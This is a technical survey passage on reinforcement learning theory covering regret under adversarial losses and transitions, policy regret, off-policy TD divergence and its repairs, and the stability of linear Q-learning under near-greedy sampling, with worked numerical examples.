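Sublinear regret is achievable if only the losses change. *No-Regret Online Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Losses and Transitions* (Jin, Rouyer and colleagues, 2023) describes existing algorithms whose regret grows as √T even when an adversary picks the losses arbitrarily. When the transitions are fixed, a policy's expected number of visits to each state-action pair is the same in every episode. Its total expected loss then depends only on the sum of the losses at each pair, so the best fixed policy is the one that is optimal for the average losses.

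Tasks that never restart need another assumption. When the learner changes its policy, it starts from a state the old policy led to, which affects its losses for a while. The setting of Even-Dar and colleagues, which *Online learning with dynamics* (2020) revisits, therefore requires that the effect of the initial state distribution on later ones shrink at some minimum rate under every policy.

Changing transitions are much harder to handle. Estimating the average transition probabilities can mislead the learner. Suppose both steps of a two-step task succeed in half of all episodes and would both fail in the other half. The task succeeds half the time, but in a model with the average transition probabilities, each step succeeds independently half the time, so the task succeeds only a quarter of the time.

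Jin and colleagues prove a regret bound of order √T + C over T episodes, where C measures how much the transitions vary in total. The bound is useful if the adversary tampers with only a few episodes. If it changes the transitions in every episode, C can be proportional to T, and the bound then doesn't rule out the learner doing badly forever.

They also write that adversarial transitions make no-regret learning impossible. This needs qualification after Wang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, who give an algorithm with sublinear regret for transitions that change arbitrarily between episodes. With S states and A actions at each step, its regret is of order

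√((SA)ᴷ T)

up to logarithms. They prove a matching lower bound, so the exponential dependence on the length of the episode is unavoidable. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, (SA)ᴷ is about 10¹⁶. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 10¹⁴ episodes before the bound improves on the trivial one, in which the learner suffers the maximum loss at every step. For tasks of any length, then, learning is possible in principle and hopeless in practice.

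The exponent comes from treating each possible trajectory separately. Wang and colleagues' algorithm reweights whole observed trajectories to estimate how often another policy would have produced them, and it never estimates transitions.

They also show that the best fixed policy may need memory, which it never does in an ordinary MDP. Early states can reveal which transitions the adversary has chosen for the episode, and a policy that remembers those states can use this information later. In their example with five episodes and two alternating sets of transitions, the best memoryless policy has an average loss of 2/5, while a policy with memory has zero loss.

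Much of the difficulty comes from how little the learner sees. If it saw the complete transitions and losses after each episode, it could compute how every policy would have done and treat each policy as an expert. With 20 states and 4 actions there are about 10¹² memoryless policies, but the regret bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, which is about 28. If each episode's loss lies between 0 and 1, regret over 10,000 episodes is at most 372, whatever the transitions. The remaining obstacle is computation, since the learner would have to update a trillion weights after every episode. *Online Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Adversarially Chosen Transition Probability Distributions* (2013) studies this full-information case and proves regret bounds under a mixing assumption. It cites an earlier hardness result for deterministic transitions, but the mixing assumption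 rules out such transitions.

### When the adversary reacts to the learner

Wang and colleagues' adversary knows the learner's algorithm but fixes all transitions and losses in advance. If the adversary reacts to what the learner does, the usual definition of regret becomes misleading, as Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain. Let fₜ be the loss at round t, which may depend on all the learner's actions X₁, …, Xₜ so far. Ordinary regret against a fixed action y is

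Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, y)

The second sum describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary reacts to the learner's real history while the learner secretly plays y. Arora and colleagues propose policy regret instead:

Σ fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ) − Σ fₜ(y, …, y)

Now the second sum is the loss the learner would really have had if it had played y from the start.

A learner can have zero ordinary regret but large policy regret. Suppose an opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. In each round, the learner loses 0.2 if both cooperate, 0.6 if both defect, nothing if only it defects, and 1 if only it cooperates. A learner that always defects loses 0.6 in every round after the first. Its ordinary regret is zero, because cooperating against the same opponent moves would have lost more. But if it had always cooperated, the opponent would have too,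 and it would have lost only 0.2 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, its policy regret is about 4,000.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret. It doesn't in this example. A learner that always cooperates has no policy regret, but its ordinary regret is 0.2 per round, because ordinary regret is calculated as if the opponent would have kept cooperating even if the learner had defected. An algorithm that minimised ordinary regret would therefore stop cooperating, even though cooperating is better.

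No algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every reacting adversary. Arora and colleagues' proof uses an adversary that looks only at the learner's first action. If that is the action the learner was most likely to choose, every later loss is 1, and otherwise every later loss is 0. Ordinary regret is zero because no later action affects the loss, but policy regret grows in proportion to T. As with a fatal action, the learner cannot recover from a bad first choice. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) uses the same construction for MDPs with a second player, where the adversary reacts to the learner's first policy.

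Learning becomes possible if the adversary has a limited memory, so that its losses depend only on the learner's current action and the previous m. The opponent who copies the last move has m = 1. Arora and colleagues make the learner hold each action for a batch of τ rounds and update only once per batch, using the average loss. After the first m rounds of a batch, the adversary remembers nothing but the current action, so the learner sees what playing that action permanently would cost. If the original algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds, the policy regret of the batched version is at most

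τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ

Longer batches reduce the effect of old actions but leave the learner with fewer updates. For EXP3, the best batch length τ is proportional to T^(1/3), which gives a policy regret bound proportional to T^(2/3). With two actions, m = 1 and a million rounds, that bound is about 43,000, or 4 percent of the rounds, compared with about 3,100 for EXP3's ordinary regret. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same memory assumption to whole policies, so the adversary's response to a policy stops changing once the learner has kept it for m episodes.

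A benchmark that ignores how the adversary reacts can also be too demanding. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) compares a seller's revenue with the best possible revenue for the requests that arrived, and proves that the ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero for every policy. Suppose a seller has one item and the first buyer offers 0.01. The next buyer offers 1 if the seller accepts and nothing if the seller refuses. A seller who accepts earns 0.01, which is 1 percent of the best possible revenue from those two offers. But no policy could have earned more, because the offer of 1 appears only after the item is sold.

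## Shared features: how the sampling distribution changes the answer

When discounted Q-learning keeps a separate entry for every state and action, sampling frequencies affect how fast the estimates converge but not the values they converge to. Once several states share a weight, the frequencies also help determine the limit, and some frequencies make the estimates grow without bound, even if the behaviour policy is fixed, the learner keeps visiting every state and nobody tampers with the data.

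Large problems force learners to share weights. An image of just 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible states, far too many for a table. In linear function approximation, a list of numbers φ(s), called features, describes each state, and the estimated value is a weighted sum of them:

V_w(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + wₙφₙ(s)

The learner stores only the weights. A table is the special case in which each state has its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

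The theory is simplest for predicting the value of a fixed policy, because the target then contains no maximum. After a transition from s to s′ with reward r, TD(0) changes the weights as follows:

w ← w + α [ r + γV_w(s′) − V_w(s) ] φ(s)

Each weight moves in proportion to its feature, so correcting the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for other states with the same features.

### The projected Bellman equation

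Let d(s) be the fraction of updates that start from state s, and let T_πV be the table of average targets when V supplies the value of the next state. The mean update is then

Σ d(s) [ (T_πV_w)(s) − V_w(s) ] φ(s), with the sum running over all states s.

If the weights converge, this sum must be zero for every weight. In a table, each weight belongs to a single state, so the Bellman error must be zero in every state, whatever the frequencies. With fewer weights than states, the errors in different states only have to cancel out in each sum, and d(s) determines how much each error counts.

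The same condition describes a regression. Suppose we freeze the targets and choose the weights that minimise the squared difference from them, counting each state in proportion to d(s). Setting the derivative to zero gives the sum above, with frozen targets. TD(0) therefore looks for weights that are the best fit to the targets they themselves produce:

V_w = Π_d T_πV_w

This is the projected Bellman equation. The projection Π_d replaces any table with the closest one the features can represent, using a distance determined by d. For example, if two states with immediate rewards of 1 and 0 share one weight and γ = 0, the solution is the fraction of updates that start from the first state.

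Q-learning has a similar equation, with features for state-action pairs and a maximum in the target. *Regularized Q-learning* (Lim, Kim and Lee, 2022) derives this equation and points out that it may have no solution. *Understanding the theoretical properties of projected Bellman equation, linear Q-learning* (Lim and Lee, 2025) gives a condition under which the equation has exactly one solution and Q-learning with a fixed behaviour policy converges to it. Roughly, each weight's damping effect on itself must exceed the combined influence of all the other weights. Tables satisfy this condition if every pair keeps occurring, but many sets of shared features don't. Lim and Lee also show by example that the limit can produce a suboptimal policy even when the condition holds.

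### Why on-policy data is safe

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997), in *An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that TD learning with linear features converges with probability 1 on a single trajectory of the policy it evaluates. The main step concerns the map P that replaces each state's value with the average value of the next state. Measure the size of a table by

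‖V‖² = Σ d(s) V(s)²

where d is the policy's stationary distribution. The square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the square of PV in state s is at most the average of V(s′)² over next states. If we now average over s as well, the next state has distribution d too, because one step under the policy leaves a stationary distribution unchanged. Therefore ‖PV‖ ≤ ‖V‖.

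T_π therefore multiplies the distance between two tables by at most γ. Projection can't increase this distance, so the combined map is a contraction and the projected Bellman equation has exactly one solution. If the features aren't redundant, the mean update always moves the weights closer to that solution. The noise from a trajectory then averages out much as it does for a table.

The features may be unable to represent the true value function, so the solution usually differs from it. But its error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the features allow, or 10 times at γ = 0.9. TD(λ), which relies more on observed rewards and less on estimates as λ rises from 0 to 1, has a factor of (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ). At the same γ, this is 5.5 for λ = 0.5 and 1 for λ = 1.

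The proof fails if d isn't stationary, because P can then make a table larger. A shorter companion paper, *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation*, reports that for any stationary distribution and any different sampling distribution, TD(0) diverges for some Markov chain with that stationary distribution and some set of features.

### Two states and one weight

In a two-state example, state 1 has estimated value w and leads to state 2, which has estimated value 2w and leads back to itself. All rewards are zero, so the correct weight w is 0, and the features can represent the correct values exactly. The discount factor γ is 0.9.

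- An update from state 1 has the target 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w, which is 0.8w above the estimate. The feature is 1, so the update pushes w by 0.8w.
- An update from state 2 has the same target, which is 0.2w below the estimate. The feature is 2, so the update pushes w by −0.4w.

If a share p of updates start from state 1, the mean update is

0.8pw − 0.4(1 − p)w = (1.2p − 0.4)w

The weight shrinks towards 0 if p is below one third and grows without bound if p is above it. At γ = 0.99, the weight grows once p exceeds about 4 percent.

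Raising w to bring state 1 closer to its target raises the estimate for state 2 by twice as much, so the target moves away. A learner following this policy would soon enter state 2 and stay there, and every later update would reduce w. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, describe how off-policy data removes this correction. Their behaviour policy goes left or right with equal probability, while the learner evaluates the policy that always goes right. Half of the updates start from state 1, and the mean update is 0.2w. With a step size of 0.1, a thousand mean updates multiply w by about 400 million, and a smaller step size only slows the growth.

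Coverage doesn't help this learner, which already visits both states about equally often. Tabular TD(0) would converge to the correct values on the same data.

*Convergence of off-policy TD(0) with linear function approximation for reversible Markov chains* (Overmars, Goseling and Boucherie, 2025) shows that TD(0) can converge despite some mismatch between the sampling process and the target process. It compares how strongly each process favours moving from state i to state j over moving back. If these ratios differ by at most a factor c for every pair of states, TD(0) converges for any non-redundant features as long as γ < 2/(c + 1). At γ = 0.9, c can be up to about 1.22, and at γ = 0.99 only about 1.02. The theorem requires that every possible transition can also occur in reverse, which excludes the two-state example. A lemma in the same paper drops this requirement and guarantees a stable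 mean update on that chain for any non-redundant features if p is below about 18 percent. With the features 1 and 2, p only has to be below one third.

### Baird's counterexample

In 1995, Baird published an example in which the features can represent every possible value function. Its six states form a star. Under the target policy, the five outer states lead to the inner state, which leads back to itself, and all rewards are zero. In the usual version, the estimate is w₀ + 2wᵢ for outer state i and 2w₀ + w₆ for the inner state, so there are seven weights for six states.

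If the learner updates all six states equally often, the weights diverge at γ = 0.99, which is above the threshold of 14/15 for these features. Five sixths of the updates start from outer states, and they raise the shared weight w₀ whenever the inner state's estimate is higher. As in the two-state example, the inner state's estimate then rises by twice as much as w₀. Adding more features therefore isn't a reliable remedy.

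Sutton and Barto later named the combination of function approximation, off-policy data and bootstrapping (using current estimates in the targets) the "deadly triad". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* uses the triad to explain why TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon program, avoided this problem. TD-Gammon used function approximation and bootstrapping, but learned from games played by the policy it was evaluating.

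### Converging to a very poor answer

*The Fixed Points of Off-Policy TD* (Kolter, 2011) uses another two-state chain to show that preventing divergence isn't enough. From either state, the chain moves to each of the two states with probability 1/2. The discount factor is 0.99, and the rewards make the true values 1 and 1.05. The single feature equals 1 in the first state and 1.051 in the second, so a weight of 1 gives almost perfect estimates.

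The solution of the projected Bellman equation depends on the share of updates that start from the first state:

| Share from the first state | Solution for the weight | Does TD(0) converge to it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (on-policy) | 0.998 | Yes |
| 0.70 | 1.31 | Yes |
| 0.71 | 3.7 | Yes |
| 0.711 | 10.5 | Yes |
| 0.715 | −0.06 | No |
| 0.72 | 0.54 | No |

At a share of about 0.7114, the mean update no longer depends on the weight and the equation has no solution. Just below that share, TD(0) converges, but its limit grows without bound as the share approaches 0.7114. At 0.711, the estimates are about ten times too high, even though the features allow an error below 0.001. So no bound like the on-policy one can hold for every sampling distribution.

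### Interruptions change the preferred action

Overriding some of tabular Q-learning's actions doesn't change the greedy policy it ends up with, as long as coverage holds. When states share a weight, the final policy can change, as the following invented example shows.

A learner encounters states A and B equally often, and only immediate rewards matter. The action "go" earns 1 in A and 0 in B, but the learner uses a single weight to estimate its value in both states. The action "stay" always earns 0.4. If the learner explores uniformly, half of its samples of "go" come from each state and the weight converges to 0.5, so the learner prefers "go" to "stay".

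Now suppose a supervisor forces "stay" half the time in A. The learner then executes "go" on a quarter of its visits to A and on half of its visits to B. Only a third of the samples of "go" come from A, so the weight converges to 1/3, and the learner prefers "stay". If the interruptions stopped, this preference would lower its average reward by 0.1 per step.

The preference flips once interruptions take effect more than a third of the time. If their probability approaches 1, as in Orseau and Armstrong's schedules, the estimate for "go" approaches 0. The supervisor hasn't changed any reward, and the learner still tries both actions infinitely often in both states. A tabular learner's estimates for "go" would be 1 in A and 0 in B, with or without interruptions.

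The learner doesn't bootstrap here, so methods that only prevent divergence don't help. It could instead count each sample of "go" in A twice, which brings the weight back to 0.5. To do this, it must know how often the supervisor overrides it. The corrections also grow as interruptions become more reliable. If only one interruption in 1,000 fails, the learner must count each remaining sample 1,000 times, which makes the estimate very noisy.

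### Repairs

Most repairs are meant to stabilize off-policy bootstrapping, but they don't all lead to the same estimates. The table compares them on the first two-state example, with γ = 0.9 and equal numbers of updates from both states. If the mean update is positive, the weight diverges.

| Method | Mean update | What it provides | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD(0), with or without importance weights for single actions | 0.2w | Correct average target in each state | Can diverge |
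| Importance weights for the whole history | −0.4w in the long run | The on-policy solution, in theory | Variance grows exponentially |
| Emphatic weighting | −3.4w | Convergence | Weights on samples can have infinite variance |
| Residual gradient | −0.34w | Convergence | Needs two independent next states, and solves a different problem |
| Gradient correction (TDC) | −0.016w | Convergence to a solution of the projected equation | Second set of weights, often slow, solution can be poor |
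| Target network | 8 percent growth per refresh, if fully fitted | Convergence if the targets respond weakly enough | Can still diverge |
| Penalty on large estimates, strength 0.1 | −0.05w | Convergence if the penalty is strong enough | Bias towards zero |

#### Reweighting the data

The usual importance weight is the probability of the action taken under the target policy divided by its probability under the behaviour policy. In the example, it is 2 for going right and 0 for going left. This weighting gives the correct average target in each state, but the behaviour policy still determines how often each state occurs, so TD(0) still diverges.

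Multiplying the ratios of all actions since the start also corrects the state frequencies. But after 20 steps, this product is about a million in one run out of a million and zero in the rest. Sutton and colleagues consider this approach infeasible for tasks that never restart.

Their emphatic method discounts old ratios instead. It multiplies each importance-weighted update by

Fₜ = γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁ + 1

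where ρₜ₋₁ is the previous action's ratio and F starts at 1. States that the target policy would often reach from the behaviour policy's states therefore count more. In the example, the total weight on state 1 stays at 0.5, while the weight on state 2 rises from 0.5 to 9.5. Sutton and colleagues prove that this always makes the mean update stable for non-redundant features, and they credit Yu with a proof of convergence with probability 1.

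Emphatic weighting also works well in Kolter's example. For all the visit frequencies in the table above, the emphatic frequencies are close to one half each, and the solution is about 0.998. But emphatic weighting adds noise. In the example where the learner evaluates always going right, each step multiplies the expected square of F by 1.62 and adds a positive amount, so the variance of F grows without limit.

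Kolter proposes reweighting the recorded samples so that averaging over next states and then projecting never enlarges a function that the features can represent. Of the weightings that meet this condition, his method picks the one closest to the original data. The remaining error is at most (1 + γκ)/(1 − γ) times the smallest possible error, where κ is 1 for on-policy data and grows with the mismatch. At γ = 0.9 and κ = 2, this factor is 28. The method requires optimising the weights of all samples, and Kolter leaves open how best to choose these weights in practice.

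#### Following a true gradient

TD(0) ignores the effect of the weights on the target, so it isn't gradient descent. Baird's residual gradient method includes this effect and minimises the average squared Bellman error, so the target can't grow without bound. But the squared error from a single sampled next state includes the variance of the target. Minimising it would push the estimates for possible next states closer together, even when their true values differ. The method therefore needs two independent samples of the next state from the same state, which a simulator can supply but a real trajectory usually can't.

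Gradient TD methods avoid this problem by minimising the error in the projected Bellman equation. One of them, TDC, uses a second set of weights v to estimate the current error from the features:

w ← w + α [ δφ(s) − γφ(s′) (v·φ(s)) ]

v ← v + β [ δ − v·φ(s) ] φ(s)

Here δ is the bracket from the TD(0) update, β is a second step size, and v·φ(s) is the weighted sum of the features with weights v. Once v has caught up, the mean update in the two-state example is

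−(1.2p − 0.4)² w/(4 − 3p)

This is never positive for a positive w, so w can't diverge. But at p = 1/2 it is only −0.016w, so with a step size of 0.1, w takes nearly 3,000 updates to shrink a hundredfold. At p = 1/3 it is zero for every w because every weight solves the projected equation.

In Kolter's example, a gradient method converges to the solutions in the table even where TD(0) diverges, so at a share of 0.715 it estimates −0.06 for a state whose true value is 1. Least-squares TD, which estimates the whole projected equation from data and solves it directly, gives the same answer. However, with 1,000 features it has to store and update a matrix with a million entries.

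Neither objective is always better. *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) cites small examples by Scherrer in which the more accurate solution is sometimes the projected one and sometimes the minimum of the squared Bellman error. The projected error for Q-learning can have local minima, and Lim and colleagues warn that the gradient version of the algorithm may get stuck in one.

#### Holding the target still

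A target network is a frozen copy of the weights that supplies the targets for K updates before the learner refreshes it. *A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, 2026) proves convergence for any K under two main conditions. With the target frozen, each update must shrink the distance between any two sets of weights by a fixed factor, and the effect of changing the target must be smaller than this shrinkage. The noise must also be small enough. The average error then falls geometrically to a floor that depends on the step size but not on K. The theorem assumes independent samples, and for nonlinear estimates it assumes the two conditions without showing when they hold.

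The first two-state example violates the second condition. The mean update at p = 1/2 is −2.5w plus 2.7 times the frozen weight, so each complete fit to the frozen target multiplies w by 2.7/2.5 = 1.08. Refreshing the target less often slows the divergence but doesn't stop it.

In Baird's example, a long enough refresh period prevents divergence. Because the features can represent any value function, the learner can fit the frozen targets exactly. Each refresh then applies T_π to the whole table, which shrinks the largest error by the factor γ. *Target Networks and Over-parameterization Stabilize Off-policy Bootstrapping with Function Approximation* (2024) studies this combination of frozen targets and over-parameterization.

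#### Penalising large estimates

Lim and colleagues add a penalty of strength η to Q-learning, which pulls the estimates towards zero. They prove that, for a large enough η, the changed equation has exactly one solution, and Q-learning converges to it if the features are non-negative and orthogonal and the samples are independent. In the first two-state example, any η above 0.08 would be enough at p = 1/2.

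The penalty can introduce a large bias. In the tabular case, it has the same effect as dividing both the rewards and the discount factor by 1 + η. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, a state that yields a reward of 1 on every step has a true value of 10 but an estimated value of 5.

*Target Networks and Over-parameterization* cites a 2022 result by Manek and Kolter that a penalised solution can be worse than leaving all weights at zero. In Kolter's chain at a share of 0.72, for example, the right weight is about 1, but every penalty strong enough to stabilise TD(0) makes the weight negative. A stronger penalty brings the weight closer to zero but never makes it positive.

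### Neural networks

Even on-policy data doesn't guarantee convergence when the estimates are a nonlinear function of the weights. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy describe a smooth nonlinear approximator for which TD(0) diverges, though they call it somewhat contrived and leave open whether ordinary neural networks can behave this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* states that any two parts of the deadly triad are safe together, but this example shows that the statement is too broad unless the approximator is linear.

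Deep Q-learning combines all three parts, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out. It uses a neural network, puts its own estimates in the targets, and trains on past transitions from a replay buffer. Changing which transitions the buffer keeps or replays therefore changes d, and possibly the limit. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) cites experiments from 2021 in which neural networks showed the same instability as linear methods, even after some pre-training of their features.

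In *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026) prove that two-layer networks converge in the limit of infinite width, even when the features change. Earlier proofs for neural networks either kept the features close to their starting point or guaranteed only that the estimates were good at some time during training.

The network is described by the distribution of its neurons' parameters, and the updates include random noise and a penalty on large parameters. If the target were frozen, this distribution would approach a unique best fit at a speed that depends on ρτ, where τ is the noise level and ρ measures how quickly the noisy process settles. Because the real target moves with the network, the analysis also uses a constant L that bounds how strongly the target affects the update. If ρτ > L, the distribution converges exponentially fast to a unique limit. As with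 target networks, the estimates must approach the current target faster than the target moves.

The convergence condition doesn't require on-policy data, although the accompanying error bound uses the stationary distribution of the evaluated policy. If the network can represent the true values, the root-mean-square error is at most

√(τD/(1 − γ))

where D measures how far the neurons' parameters must depart from the pattern that the noise and penalty alone would produce. With τ = 0.01, D = 10 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. Settai and colleagues also extend the result to soft Q-learning, an off-policy method that rewards randomness in the policy and so replaces the maximum with a smooth function. Their theorems describe an infinitely wide network that follows the mean update, so they don't yet cover a finite network that learns from individual transitions.

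Gradient methods now exist for neural networks too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025) builds on Patterson and colleagues' 2022 extension of the projected Bellman error to nonlinear estimates. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) sketches a convergence proof for TDC with a neural network, but the proof assumes samples drawn independently from the evaluated policy's own state distribution, so it doesn't address off-policy data. According to *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most deep reinforcement learning algorithms, including DQN, SAC and PPO, still learn values with updates that ignore the target's dependence on the weights, as TD(0) does.

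## Shared features when the learner also chooses the data

When a learner with shared features follows a fixed behaviour policy, its weights can diverge. If the learner instead uses its weights to choose actions, the sampling frequencies change with the weights, which can keep the weights bounded. But this feedback can also create several stable solutions, some of them bad, even when the features can represent Q* exactly.

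Convergence proofs for a fixed policy rely on demanding conditions. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) prove that linear Q-learning converges with probability 1 if, roughly, the squared features of the sampled actions are more than 2γ² times those of the greedy actions for all weights. If the features have the same length for every action, the condition can hold only for γ below about 0.71. They expect it to hold rarely in practice, and suggest that when γ is close to 1, a policy's data generalises safely only to similar greedy policies. The behaviour policy should then stay close to the greedy one, which changes with the weights.

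### Why near-greedy sampling pulls large weights back

Suppose a single state has two actions that both lead back to it, and the learner has one weight w. Action a gives a reward of 1 and has the feature 1, while action b gives 2 and has the feature 2, so their estimated values are w and 2w. Let γ = 0.9. When w is positive, b looks better, so every target contains 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w. An update from a pushes w by 1 + 0.8w, and an update from b pushes it by 4 − 0.4w. If a share p of the updates come from a, the mean update is

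(4 − 3p) + (1.2p − 0.4)w

Under uniform sampling this is 2.5 + 0.2w, so a positive weight grows without bound. Under ε-greedy sampling with ε = 0.01, p is 0.005 and the weight settles at about 10.1. The estimate for b is then about 20.2, close to its true value of 20. The estimate for a is 10.1, well below its true value of 19, but the learner still prefers the right action.

The same mechanism works for any number of weights. Let Q_w be the estimate with weights w. Under the mean update, half the squared length of the weights changes at the rate

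E[Q_w(s,a) r] + γ E[Q_w(s,a) max_b Q_w(s′,b)] − E[Q_w(s,a)²]

where E is the long-run average under the current policy. If that policy is greedy, the maximum is simply the estimate for the action the learner takes next. The next state and action have the same long-run distribution as the current ones, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the average product of their estimates is at most E[Q_w(s,a)²]. The last two terms together are therefore at most −(1 − γ)E[Q_w(s,a)²]. This pull grows with the square of the weights, while the reward term grows only in proportion to them. So once the weights are large enough, they shrink, as they do when a learner evaluates a fixed policy on its own data.

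Exploration weakens the argument because the learner then sometimes takes an action other than the maximizing one. Under a fixed behaviour policy, nothing keeps the actions taken close to the maximizing ones.

### The tamed Gibbs policy

Meyn (2023), in *Stability of Q-Learning Through Design and Optimism*, turns this argument into a theorem for a policy known as the tamed Gibbs policy. With m actions, it chooses action a in state s with probability

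ε/m + (1 − ε) exp(κ_w Q_w(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(κ_w Q_w(s,b))

where κ_w = κ/max(1, ‖w‖) and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The first part is uniform exploration. The second is softmax, whose sharpness κ_w falls as the weights grow. Once the weights are longer than 1, multiplying them all by ten leaves the policy unchanged, because the estimates grow tenfold and the sharpness falls tenfold. In the example above with κ = 5, the softmax part chooses a about 0.7 percent of the time whether w is 1 or 1,000.

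Meyn assumes finitely many states and actions, the usual step-size conditions, and features that aren't redundant under purely random actions. Random actions must also lead to a single long-run distribution. If κ is large enough and

ε < (1 − γ)² / [ (1 − γ)² + γ² ]

then the weights eventually stay within a fixed bound with probability 1, wherever they start, and the projected Bellman equation has at least one solution. The frequencies in that equation are now those of the policy that the solution itself produces. Before this result, researchers knew of a solution only in special cases.

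The limit on exploration is strict, at 10 percent for γ = 0.75, about 1.2 percent for γ = 0.9 and about 0.01 percent for γ = 0.99. It is probably stricter than necessary, since for exact ε-greedy sampling the Cauchy–Schwarz argument gives an inward pull whenever ε is below 1 − γ², which is 19 percent at γ = 0.9. But some limit seems necessary, because the solution was unstable at higher exploration rates in Meyn's numerical study of Baird's counterexample.

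*Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the stability to continued exploration when the weights are large. This seems to be the wrong cause, because Meyn's theorem requires exploration to stay below a limit, and Meyn finds the inward pull easier to prove for ε-greedy sampling, which has no taming. Taming mainly keeps the policy smooth, which the rest of the proof requires.

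Meyn proves only that a solution exists for ε-greedy sampling itself, and the learner may have to randomise between tied actions at that solution. If the greedy policy at the solution is unique, the mean update also pulls nearby weights towards the solution. Whether the weights converge remained open for both policies.

### How fast the weights return

Liu and colleagues, who proved a convergence rate for tables, also give a rate for shared features. They use the tamed policy and make the same assumptions about the environment and the step sizes, which are again proportional to 1/(t + t₀)^ν. The exploration rate must also be small enough, and κ and t₀ large enough. For ν = 1, the expected squared length of the weights eventually satisfies

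E‖w_t‖² ≤ B₁‖w₀‖²/(t + t₀)^c + B₂

where B₁, B₂ and c are positive constants. The influence of the starting weights w₀ fades, but B₂ remains. In the corresponding theorem for tables, the error goes to zero.

The proof requires the policy to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a change in the weights changes the action probabilities by at most a constant times as much. Exact ε-greedy sampling fails this requirement because its probabilities jump at ties. When features are shared and no bound on the weights is known in advance, the constant must also shrink as the weights grow. Suppose the weights and estimates are around 1,000. Under ordinary softmax at temperature 1, widening the gap between two tied actions by 1 raises the better one's probability from 50 to 73 percent. Because the sampling frequencies multiply the estimates, the mean update can then change by hundreds. With tamed sharpness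 and κ = 1, the probability rises only to 50.025 percent, so the mean update changes by an amount comparable to the change in the weights.

Liu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on a seven-state version of Baird's problem, with γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1, κ = 100 and a constant step size of 0.1. The weights stayed bounded in all ten runs of 1,500 steps. This is weak support for the theorem because the exploration rate was about 1,000 times Meyn's limit for that discount factor. Also, every action leads to the seventh state in the environment as they describe it, so the learner would collect nearly all its data there. Divergence in Baird's example comes from updates that start in the other states.

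Their theorem averages over runs, so individual runs can still make large excursions. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem*, by the same authors, proves results for individual runs under the same conditions on the policy and environment, for non-redundant features. With probability 1, the distance between the weights and a fixed ball around the origin goes to zero. For step sizes proportional to (t+3)^(−ν), with ν between 2/3 and 1, the distance eventually falls faster than t^(−ζ) for any ζ below 3ν/4 − 1/2. At ν = 0.9, the upper limit on ζ is 0.175, so cutting the guaranteed distance to a tenth takes roughly 500,000 times as many steps. With slightly smaller steps, a bound holds at all times simultaneously with high probability. The proof also requires each change in the weights to be at most proportional to the step size and the current length of the weights, which rules out the rare,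 ever-larger jumps in the paper's example of an unbounded process.

None of these results bounds the quality of the final policy. The weight vectors w and −w have the same length but rank the actions in opposite orders, so a ball that contains a good policy's weights also contains their negation. Once inside the ball, the weights may converge, cycle or wander. Computational hardness is another reason not to expect a general guarantee of optimality. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Kane and others that computing an optimal policy is NP-hard even when the features can represent Q* exactly.

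### One weight: fixed sampling can fail

Mehta and Meyn (2026), in *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning*, investigate whether boundedness leads to convergence. They begin with a single weight, non-negative features and a fixed behaviour policy. Let R be the average squared feature of the sampled actions. Let R′ be the average product of a sampled action's feature and the largest feature available in the next state. Their paper minimises costs, but in terms of rewards, the result is as follows:

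- If γR′ < R, the projected equation has one solution, and the mean update leads to it from any starting weight.
- If γR′ > R and the average of reward times feature is positive, there is no solution.
- If γR′ > R and that average is negative, there are two solutions, one of them unstable. A weight that starts beyond the unstable solution diverges.

(The paper prints the two sign conditions the other way round, but its formula for the mean update and its numerical examples imply this order.)

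The one-state example above, with rewards of 1 and 2 and uniform sampling, has no solution, since R = 2.5, γR′ = 2.7 and all rewards are positive. If the rewards are −1 and −2 instead, the mean update for positive w is −2.5 + 0.2w. A weight that starts above 12.5 grows forever, while one that starts below 12.5 converges to about −2.2, where the learner correctly prefers action a.

Mehta and Meyn produce all three cases with a state that follows a random process and actions chosen by coin flips. In each case, the tamed policy pulls large weights back. They prove that with a single weight, a small enough ε and a large enough κ, Q-learning under this policy converges with probability 1 to one of finitely many solutions, which may differ between runs. With two weights, the theory also allows the estimates to approach a repeating cycle, and with more weights their behaviour can be more complicated.

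### Two weights: two stable solutions

Mehta and Meyn then consider the case where the features can represent Q* exactly. Q* solves the projected equation under any sampling frequencies because its Bellman error is zero for every state and action, but it needn't be the only solution.

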